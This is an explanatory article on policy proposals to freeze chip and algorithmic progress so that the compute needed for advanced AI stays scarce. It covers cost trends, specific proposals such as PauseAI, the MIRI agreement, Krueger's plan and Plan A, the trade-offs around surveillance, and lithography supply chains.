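# Halting Hardware and Algorithmic Progress to Keep AI Computing Power Scarce

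## Why AI capability gets cheaper, and what a freeze would have to stop

Halting hardware and algorithmic progress is a proposal to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expensive. Governments would stop improvements in computer chips, AI methods, or both, to keep dangerous AI out of reach of all but a few large, visible actors. The freeze would work against a trend, dating back to at least 2012, in which a given level of AI capability costs less to reach every year because each dollar buys more computing and better methods need less of it.

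Developers create an AI model by training it, which means using computers to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute is the computing power that training and inference use. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the dominant hardware for AI, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Researchers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP.

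Training a model takes far more chips at once than running it. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once the model is trained, its weights are a file that people can copy, about one terabyte in size for the top open models. Compute scarcity, which means that the computing needed for dangerous AI is too expensive or too visible for most actors to obtain, therefore has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.

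### Two rates that multiply

The cost of training a model to a given capability follows from a simple identity:

cost of a capability = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

The top of this fraction is how much computing a given level of capability requires, which depends on algorithmic efficiency. The bottom is price-performance, or how much computing one dollar buys.

If a chip costs $25,000 and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for four years, it delivers about 5 × 10^22 FLOP over its life, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then uses up about $50 million worth of chips, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. If a better method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, the chip cost falls to about $17 million. If the next generation of chips also offers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, it falls to about $11 million.

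Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much computing it took to train a program to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for the improvement of chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. Together, the two gains make the same result nearly 500 times cheaper.

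### How fast methods improve

Progress in methods is hard to measure because developers usually change their methods and increase their compute at the same time. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language model methods improved about 3x a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a third each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a different approach and estimated about 3.5x. It compared the length of the software tasks that models could complete when they shared a method but differed in compute.

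Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a higher figure of about 6x. They first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On that scale the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about half a unit. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they turned to three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. With that value fixed, whatever compute could not explain counted as better methods, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in compute is then exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or roughly 6.

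Almost all the uncertainty is in *k*. The first two LLaMA generations imply 5x and 4x a year, and the third implies 20x, which the researchers distrust but have no good reason to drop. Their full range is 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x. Barnett's survey of this literature gives a range of 3x to 60x.

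The same data suggest that a little over half of recent progress came from better methods. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues calculate that it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, though their range for that estimate is wide (0.1 to 0.5).

Evidence from inside an AI company points to a larger share for algorithms. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, published data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also said that algorithms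 have dominated the growth of capability in recent years and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to the Chinese-language outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The link between capability and the size of one training run has weakened, but Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it.

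Some methods help more at larger scale, so estimates of algorithmic progress from years when compute was growing may overstate the progress possible if compute stood still. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain looks like a factor of about 3. If the company had used its new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Davidson guesses that the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

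However, the published estimates are based on models up to 2025, and the pace has since picked up. In November 2026, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This makes 3x a year a cautious assumption and 6x a reasonable central one.

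### How fast chips get cheaper

Progress in chips is slower and easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount that buyers spent on them. The average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

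Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Over a longer span, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. These figures describe theoretical peak performance. Real workloads reach only a fraction of it, which depends on software, memory and the links between chips.

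### What each kind of freeze would delay

Suppose that a training run costs 100 million dollars today, a sum within reach of governments and large companies. The same capability would be available to almost anyone at 10,000 dollars. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year and price-performance by a factor *h*, the 10,000-fold fall takes log(10,000) ÷ log(*a* × *h*) years. With *h* at 1.49, this gives:

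| | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 6.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Chips frozen, methods free | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| Methods frozen, chips free | 23 years | 23 years |

Freezing chips alone causes a delay of a little over two years at the slower rate of progress in methods and about eleven months at the faster one. At 60x a year, the top of Barnett's range, the delay would be ten weeks. Freezing methods alone adds 17 to 19 years, which brings the total wait to 23 years however fast methods had been improving. That total depends on the chip trend, and ranges from 18 to 30 years across Epoch AI's confidence interval.

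The calculations assume that both rates stay constant for years and that neither affects the other. If scarce hardware also slowed research on methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, a chip freeze would gain more time than the table shows.

### Four limits that differ in what they hold still

Debates about compute often run together four policies that act on different quantities.

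| Policy | What it holds down | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing chip technology | The performance of each new chip | The number of chips, and what methods get out of them |
| Limiting chip numbers | The total stock of compute | The performance of each chip, and the quality of methods |
| Limiting training runs | The FLOP that go into one model | The chip stock, inference, and the quality of methods |
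| Freezing methods | Improvements in what a given amount of compute can achieve | The number of chips, their performance, and spending |

A government can adopt one of these measures without the others. The plan that Barnett analyses caps the size of training runs, tracks chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and restricts research that would undermine the cap, but it does not halt the development of chip technology.

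A cap on training runs is usually a training threshold, a legal limit on the total FLOP used to train one model. Because the limit is on operations rather than spending, cheaper chips do not change what a run at the threshold can achieve, and a chip freeze does nothing to keep the threshold effective. Better training methods, however, let such a run achieve more. If they improve efficiency 3x a year, a run at the threshold achieves after 4.2 years what would have taken a hundred times as much compute at the start. At 6x a year, this takes 2.6 years. Barnett explains that governments then have to keep lowering the threshold, which means monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably be infeasible.

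Existing laws with fixed compute thresholds already face this problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on frontier models, which both define using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or about 15 months at 6x.

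Freezing chip technology has a different weakness, because chips can keep getting cheaper without getting better. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on an H100 bought about 25% more performance at the end of that period than at the start, or about 8% more each year.

Part of a chip's price is also profit. Nvidia earns a relatively high margin, whereas Google designs its own chips and pays manufacturing partners to make them. At the end of 2025, a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google because it sets Google's production cost against Nvidia's market price. Some of the gap is therefore margin that competition could remove. Under a freeze, Nvidia could no longer stay ahead by releasing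 a better chip every year or two, and rivals would have time to catch up. If prices halved as a result, buyers would gain as much as they now do from 1.7 years of technical progress.

Manufacturing costs would fall too. Much of the cost of a chip factory, or fab, is the building and its machines. Once the owner has paid these off, it can sell chips for little more than the cost of running the fab. Engineers who make the same design for years also learn to increase the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Costs can only fall so far, because materials, power and labour always cost something. If a freeze also limited the number of chips, prices could rise instead as buyers competed for a fixed supply.

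Even at constant prices, the stock of chips would keep growing as long as fabs kept running. Epoch AI's data show that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Multiplying each quarter's spending by its performance per dollar shows that the last quarter of 2025 supplied about 25% of all the AI computing performance sold in those three years. If governments had frozen chip technology then but let fabs keep producing at the same pace, the total sold since the start of 2023 would have doubled in about a year.

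## Who has proposed a freeze, and what each proposal would stop

Since 2012, supporters of delaying a dangerous technology by holding back chips have targeted fabs, training runs, algorithmic research, and the chips themselves. Most of their proposals would stop some of these and leave others free to grow.

### Regulating fabs to delay brain emulation

In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asked in *Slowing Moore's Law* whether governments could delay whole brain emulation by regulating chip factories. Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. Many who studied the idea thought such copies were untrustworthy and might threaten human survival.

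Estimates of the computing power needed for brain emulation ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP per second, speeds that supercomputers were forecast to reach in 2019 and 2111 respectively. AI written from scratch might need far less if programmers found algorithms more efficient than the brain's. Slower hardware progress would therefore make emulation less likely to arrive first, while slower software progress would make it more likely. Slowing both might delay both technologies without changing their order.

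Gwern chose fabs as the point of control because there were few of them. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could make chips on the old 130 nm process, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and Taiwan's TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

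Gwern argued that regulation would still serve its purpose if it pushed production into many small fabs that governments could not watch. Chipmaking depends so heavily on scale and accumulated experience, he argued, that small fabs would make chips more expensive and slow their improvement. Moore's law had held for more than 60 years at the time, but this did not show that governments were unable to stop it, because none had tried and many had subsidised it.

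A body with worldwide authority, such as the UN Security Council, would enforce Gwern's proposal and could withdraw research subsidies, regulate fabs or penalise their owners. Gwern gave no duration and admitted that the harm would be enormous. Regulation would probably keep the price of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would hurt poorer countries and makers of cheap devices, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. Gwern tried to show only that a delay might be feasible, not that it would be worth this harm.

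One reader agreed in 2012 that private groups could not run secret fabs, because chips, unlike opium, need billions of dollars of equipment in one place. Another thought the industry could survive much higher prices by selling to wealthy customers. Gwern answered that a tenfold rise would be catastrophic for data centres, and that the most expensive Intel processor on one large retail site cost only $1,050. AI companies have since paid about 25 times that for a single H100. A rule that only raised prices would therefore make compute scarce by pricing out most developers, but the richest would still get chips, so it would not stop AI development at the frontier.

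Other readers pointed out that better computers help against other dangers, for example by speeding up drug design, and that nobody knew whether safe AI was simple enough to arrive before emulation. Gwern conceded that expecting safe AI to arrive first would take a lot of optimism. The essay treated AI as mainly a software problem, so holding back hardware looked like a way to favour AI over emulation. Now that the most capable AI depends on huge amounts of computing, holding back hardware would also slow AI.

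### From a cap on training to limits on technology

Later proposals start by limiting training runs. An early draft treaty for a global compute cap, which the AI policy campaigner Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would require states to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with between 10^21 and 10^24. States would also report their large concentrations of advanced chips, notify the Security Council of suspected violations and negotiate a new agency to enforce the treaty. The ban could end once that agency had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. Any state could leave the treaty on six months' notice.

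The treaty's drafters expected the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI to fall, but they did not restrict the research or chip development that would cause this. Instead, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. This cap without a freeze has the weakness Barnett describes, because governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) goes further, and its immediate demand is a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The group counts a model as more powerful if the model has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is one its developer expects to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. All UN members would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training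 runs.

The group's long-term policy starts from the fall in training costs. If a few thousand dollars of consumer hardware could one day train a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. PauseAI therefore wants governments to consider two further limits:

- **Methods.** Governments would restrict the publication of algorithms that make training or running AI much more efficient, including methods for spreading one training run over many sites. PauseAI compares this to existing bans on illegal pornography.
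- **Hardware.** Governments would limit advances in chip design and in lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on silicon. They would also limit new kinds of computing, such as photonic chips, which calculate with light, and quantum computers.

PauseAI's proposed freeze covers both hardware and algorithmic progress, the two trends that make AI cheaper. It is only an outline, with no performance limit for chips, no starting date and no account of who would inspect chip designers. The pause on AI development itself would last until developers know how to build powerful AI systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If that proves impossible, PauseAI wants the pause to be permanent.

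### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for an indefinite halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, which other powerful states might join later, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

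The agreement sorts training runs by size:

| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

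To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and keep every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside one. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a secret run on them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

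The agreement lets existing chips keep running and people keep using current models. It restricts research on both algorithms and hardware, including work on more capable general AI, the design of more powerful or efficient AI chips, and advances in how fabs make them.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it after researchers had spent several years building a record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think even a five-year pause might be too short. They consider a halt by one country nearly useless. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Coalition members would therefore use export controls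 and sanctions against outsiders, and could then disrupt their projects directly.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, because the chips survive, a government that abandoned the agreement could start training quickly. If the coalition instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal keeps the chips as a compromise between safety and political feasibility, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time.

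### Dismantling the supply chain

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger rejected that compromise and proposed dismantling the AI chip supply chain. Governments would remove advanced AI chips from use and close the factories that make them. This goes further than a freeze, which would leave today's technology in place. It also goes further than US senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centres, which would not affect existing data centres or close the chip factories.

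Krueger reasons similarly to Gwern but lists more targets. TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel trail it by perhaps a few years. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on lenses from Zeiss in Germany. All of these companies are in the United States or allied countries, so a small group of governments could shut down the most advanced production.

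Under Krueger's proposal, governments would compensate the companies they closed (a buyout) and pay people who handed in chips missing from official records (a buyback), perhaps at well above the market price. An international agreement would let countries check one another. Governments might also watch former industry employees in case they tried to restart the industry in secret. Krueger sets no end date for the freeze.

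He expects consumers to lose little except AI itself, on the grounds that laptops and phones have improved only slightly in recent years. But he concedes that governments might have to remove older chips too, which would be harder because more countries can make them. Delay also weakens the plan, because more chips and chipmaking knowledge spread each year.

### The argument over "just stop Moore's law"

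In 2026, people debated whether a freeze could hold for generations. Adam Scholl had written that training a superintelligence on a laptop is probably possible in principle. Scholl thought that bans on AI data centres or powerful GPUs, with inspections about as intrusive as the IAEA's, might provide valuable time, but expected someone to eventually build superintelligence unless governments accepted far more invasive controls.

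Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, apparently wrote the main reply. In it, he put the laptop problem more than 100 years away. If hardware came close to that point, he wrote, society could "just stop Moore's law", and if algorithms did, researchers could stop improving them. He suggested that governments could use the time gained to develop chips that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous programs.

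How long that would take depends mostly on algorithmic progress. One participant guessed that a powerful future laptop might perform 10^15 FLOP per second, compared with 10^23 for a large future training cluster. Algorithmic improvements alone would close this 10^8-fold gap in about 17 years at 3x a year, or about 10 years at 6x. Another participant estimated that it would take 10 to 15 years before models beyond today's frontier could be trained on equipment too small to count as a data centre. Stopping Moore's law would not prevent this, so the claim of a century depends on stopping algorithmic research as well.

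The two sides also disagreed about what such a stop would involve. The defender of a freeze was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment in AI research would be enough, because independent researchers would make little progress without it. AI chips costing more than $1,000 could be limited to running approved programs, much as phones and game consoles are today. A strong social stigma against building dangerous AI would also help.

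Nick Tarleton agreed that stigma would help, but thought that theoretical work alone might lead to a much more efficient kind of AI. A limit on chips would also affect far more people than nuclear rules do, since those mainly bind reactor operators and people who handle uranium. No law requires phones to run only approved programs, and buyers can choose unrestricted devices. Tarleton objected less if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and the rules bound only a few chipmakers, because most people would then notice little change. Another participant asked why anyone expected these bans to be easier to pass than a ban on data centres, which no government had yet managed. The reply was that the argument was about how intrusive a freeze would have to be, not how likely governments are to adopt one.

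### Plan A: more computing, slower algorithms

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a rival design, *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, which its six writers recommend but do not predict. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains its central deal. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would keep training and selling AI below a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI systems were roughly as capable as the most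 gifted humans, and use those systems to work on alignment.

Under Plan A, chip production continues throughout, and the consortium that runs the deal tries to make larger training runs the main source of progress, rather than better algorithms. This is because added chips stay in data centres where inspectors can see them, but once a better algorithm spreads, it permanently reduces the computing that anyone needs, including the owners of hidden chips. Plan A still makes AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing.

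Plan A is deliberately temporary. Alexander argues that a 50-year halt would probably collapse, as several arms control agreements have. Modest measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but stopping it might require interventions that look authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. The plan is therefore meant to achieve its goals before anyone can train dangerous AI on university-grade hardware.

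To deter cheating, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the other countries destroy the computing of any country that breaks the deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that they would. A government that destroyed a rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike could here protect the cheat.

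### Which input to hold back

Some commenters on Plan A prefer a variant they call Plan A*, which would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue. One commenter estimated that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue | Duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
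| *Slowing Moore’s Law* (2012) | Progress in chipmaking | Software research | Not stated | A world body such as the UN Security Council |
| Draft treaty for a compute cap | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | Progress in chips and methods | Until an agency has evidence of safety | Member states and a new agency |
| PauseAI (2024) | Training beyond GPT-4; later, perhaps, advances in chips and publication of efficient methods | Narrow AI, such as medical imaging | Until safe and under democratic control, possibly forever | UN members and a new agency |
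| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research on more capable AI and better AI chips | Use of current models and chips | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Krueger (2026) | Production and use of advanced AI chips | Most other computing | No end date | Governments, under an international agreement |
| "Just stop Moore's law" (2026) | Progress in chips and algorithms, once either brings danger close | Computing with existing technology | Potentially more than a century | Governments, with controls like those on nuclear technology |
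| Plan A (2026) | Unmonitored AI computing and rapid algorithmic progress | Chip production and training under a rising ceiling | To about 2040 | The US and China jointly |
| Plan A* (2026) | Growth in the supply of chips | Algorithmic research, more slowly | 15 to 30 years, on one estimate | Not specified separately from Plan A |

Plan A and Plan A* both depend on tracking chips, but they differ on whether the greater danger is a large stock of computing power that a government could seize and redirect, or growing knowledge that makes even a small stock dangerous.

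Plan A creates the larger stock of computing. If the deal broke down, companies could quickly switch computing built for other work to AI research. Davidson compares this computing to dry tinder. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, accepts that a version that limited computing instead of algorithms would address the problem, and adds that it would be easier to enforce.

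Plan A* has to slow algorithmic progress a great deal without banning any research. With chip price-performance frozen and supply limited, for the cost of a given capability to take 15 years to fall 10,000-fold, algorithms could improve by no more than about 1.85x a year. For it to take 30 years, the limit is about 1.36x. Recent estimates of the current rate centre on 3x to 6x a year, so scarcity would have to eliminate most of this progress. Otherwise, hidden or leftover chips would become dangerous much sooner than the 15-to-30-year estimate suggests.

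PauseAI and Scher et al. propose holding back both inputs, which avoids relying on either assumption. But this requires governments to police research as well as hardware, and it gives up more of AI's benefits. Plan A's supporters accept a growing stock of chips partly because those chips could do valuable work, including alignment research.

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, two of Plan A's writers, suggested an intermediate step that would not restrict the stock of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing between tasks, with independent auditors checking the figures. Companies would then shift computing from research on new capabilities to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress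 that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves, by about a year. They consider this delay too short on its own and would use it to set up Plan A or an indefinite halt.

### Surveillance, catastrophe and control

Supporters of very different freezes all argue that, without one, improvements in chips and methods will bring dangerous AI within reach of small groups and eventually individuals. Governments would then have to watch what people do on their own computers or accept that someone will cause a catastrophe. Supporters say that acting while training still needs thousands of specialised chips would spare governments that choice.

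Scher and colleagues use this argument to justify restricting research. They doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. Krueger fears that governments would drift towards mass surveillance if the danger grew slowly, and that they might bomb data centres and risk a world war if it appeared suddenly.

Critics answer that whoever controls the world's computing would hold dangerous power too. One commenter argued that a ban would need a world government strong enough to suppress all opposition. The commenter added that data centres are easier to hide than nuclear facilities, so enforcement would have to be more intrusive than nuclear controls, which did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

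Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse their agreement's centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research on AI methods that the agreement would restrict, so governments would watch far fewer people than they would if every computer were a threat.

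This comparison favours a freeze only if the controls stay narrow, and a halt of several decades gives governments many chances to widen them. It also depends on the kind of freeze. Plan A puts the world's most valuable computers in licensed data centres supervised by two governments, though it aims for dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. Dismantling the chips, as Krueger proposes, would leave no such computers for a government to seize, but it would still require a lasting authority with power to find hidden chips and stop anyone from rebuilding the factories.

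## Capping chip manufacturing through lithography machines and fab tools

Gwern and Krueger both based their proposals on the fact that few factories can make advanced chips. Those factories depend on a few kinds of machine, above all lithography machines. Governments could cap chip manufacturing by controlling who buys these machines, who maintains them and what factories may make with them.

### How a fab prints a chip

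A chip consists of many patterned layers, which a fab builds up one at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle for one layer:

1. The fab deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. It coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
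3. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and projects a shrunken image onto the photoresist.
4. The fab bakes and develops the wafer, which fixes the pattern in the photoresist.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the circuit pattern.
6. For some layers, the fab bombards the wafer with ions to adjust its electrical properties.
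7. The fab removes the remaining photoresist.

A wafer can take up to six months to go through all its layers, with hundreds of steps along the way.

The finer the pattern, the more transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) fit on each square millimetre. The limit on fineness follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

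The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a tightly packed row of lines. The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the machine's lenses or mirrors can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including mask design, the angle of the light and photoresist quality. In a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and in practice fabs work at around 0.3.

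| Machine | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 nm |

An immersion machine keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above the limit of 1 that applies in air. Even at the lowest possible k1, the machine cannot print lines with a half-pitch below about 36 nm in one exposure. EUV machines can print finer lines because their light has a wavelength 14 times shorter. They produce this light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates a plasma at 200,000 °C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors that take months to make.

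### Getting finer lines from the same machine

Fabs can print features smaller than one exposure allows by building a single layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches the pattern, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes with an immersion machine reduce the half-pitch from 40 nm to about 20 nm.

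Another method needs fewer exposures. The fab prints a row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow lines of film for each printed line. Repeating the process gives four lines for each printed line, with a half-pitch of about 10 nm. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines to the right lengths.

Exposing a layer several times makes chips more expensive because every pass adds masks, materials and processing steps. A layer that needs three exposures also occupies a lithography machine for three times as long, so a fab with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers.

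Multiple patterning also lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each pass has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres and is another chance for a defect. If every extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips, thirty extra exposures would leave 74% of those that would otherwise have worked. If each ruined 2%, 55% would be left.

Limiting the resolution of lithography machines therefore makes each further increase in the number of transistors on a chip more expensive, but does not set a hard limit on that number. The same would be true of a ban on high-NA machines, because double patterning with standard EUV could in theory reach a half-pitch of 6.5 nm, finer than the 8 nm a high-NA machine reaches in one exposure.

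### Who makes the machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, and Zeiss is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply optics for a prolonged period. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, but many other parts also have only a single supplier each.

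ASML also has few customers, and the two largest accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use EUV machines to make advanced processors. The three main makers of DRAM also use them to produce this working memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.

For the other steps in the cycle, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are major suppliers of deposition and etching machines, and KLA in the United States leads in inspection. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV machines, which still print most layers even on advanced chips. A cap on these tools would also affect fabs that have no EUV machines, but more companies and governments would have to cooperate. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition tools in large volumes.

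ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four high-NA models, and 279 DUV machines, according to its *Financial performance*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts revenue from the EUV machines at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. In 2009 a lithography machine cost about $40 million, according to *Slowing Moore’s Law*.

Output of lithography machines is rising quickly. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It plans to make 30% more of both in 2027 and is considering another 30% increase in 2028, which would bring the totals to about 110 and 220. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that customers still want more machines in both years than ASML plans to make.

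The machines also last a long time, and about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Fabs today have most or all of the 92 EUV machines that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025, as well as those it sold between 2013, when it introduced its standard EUV line, and 2023.

### What governments could restrict, and how soon it would matter

The mildest control would let ASML keep selling its current machines but not better ones. High-NA EUV machines are the obvious ones to ban, because ASML expects its customers to start using them for mass production only in 2027. A ban would not affect the chips fabs make now, but it would raise the cost of later generations over several years, as fabs turned to multiple patterning instead.

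Such a ban would also have to cover upgrades. In 2025 ASML upgraded EUV machines already in its customers' fabs to print 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model. The company is now expanding its range of upgrades because customers need more capacity than it can supply in new machines. If governments froze the models on sale but allowed upgrades, the output of existing fabs would keep growing.

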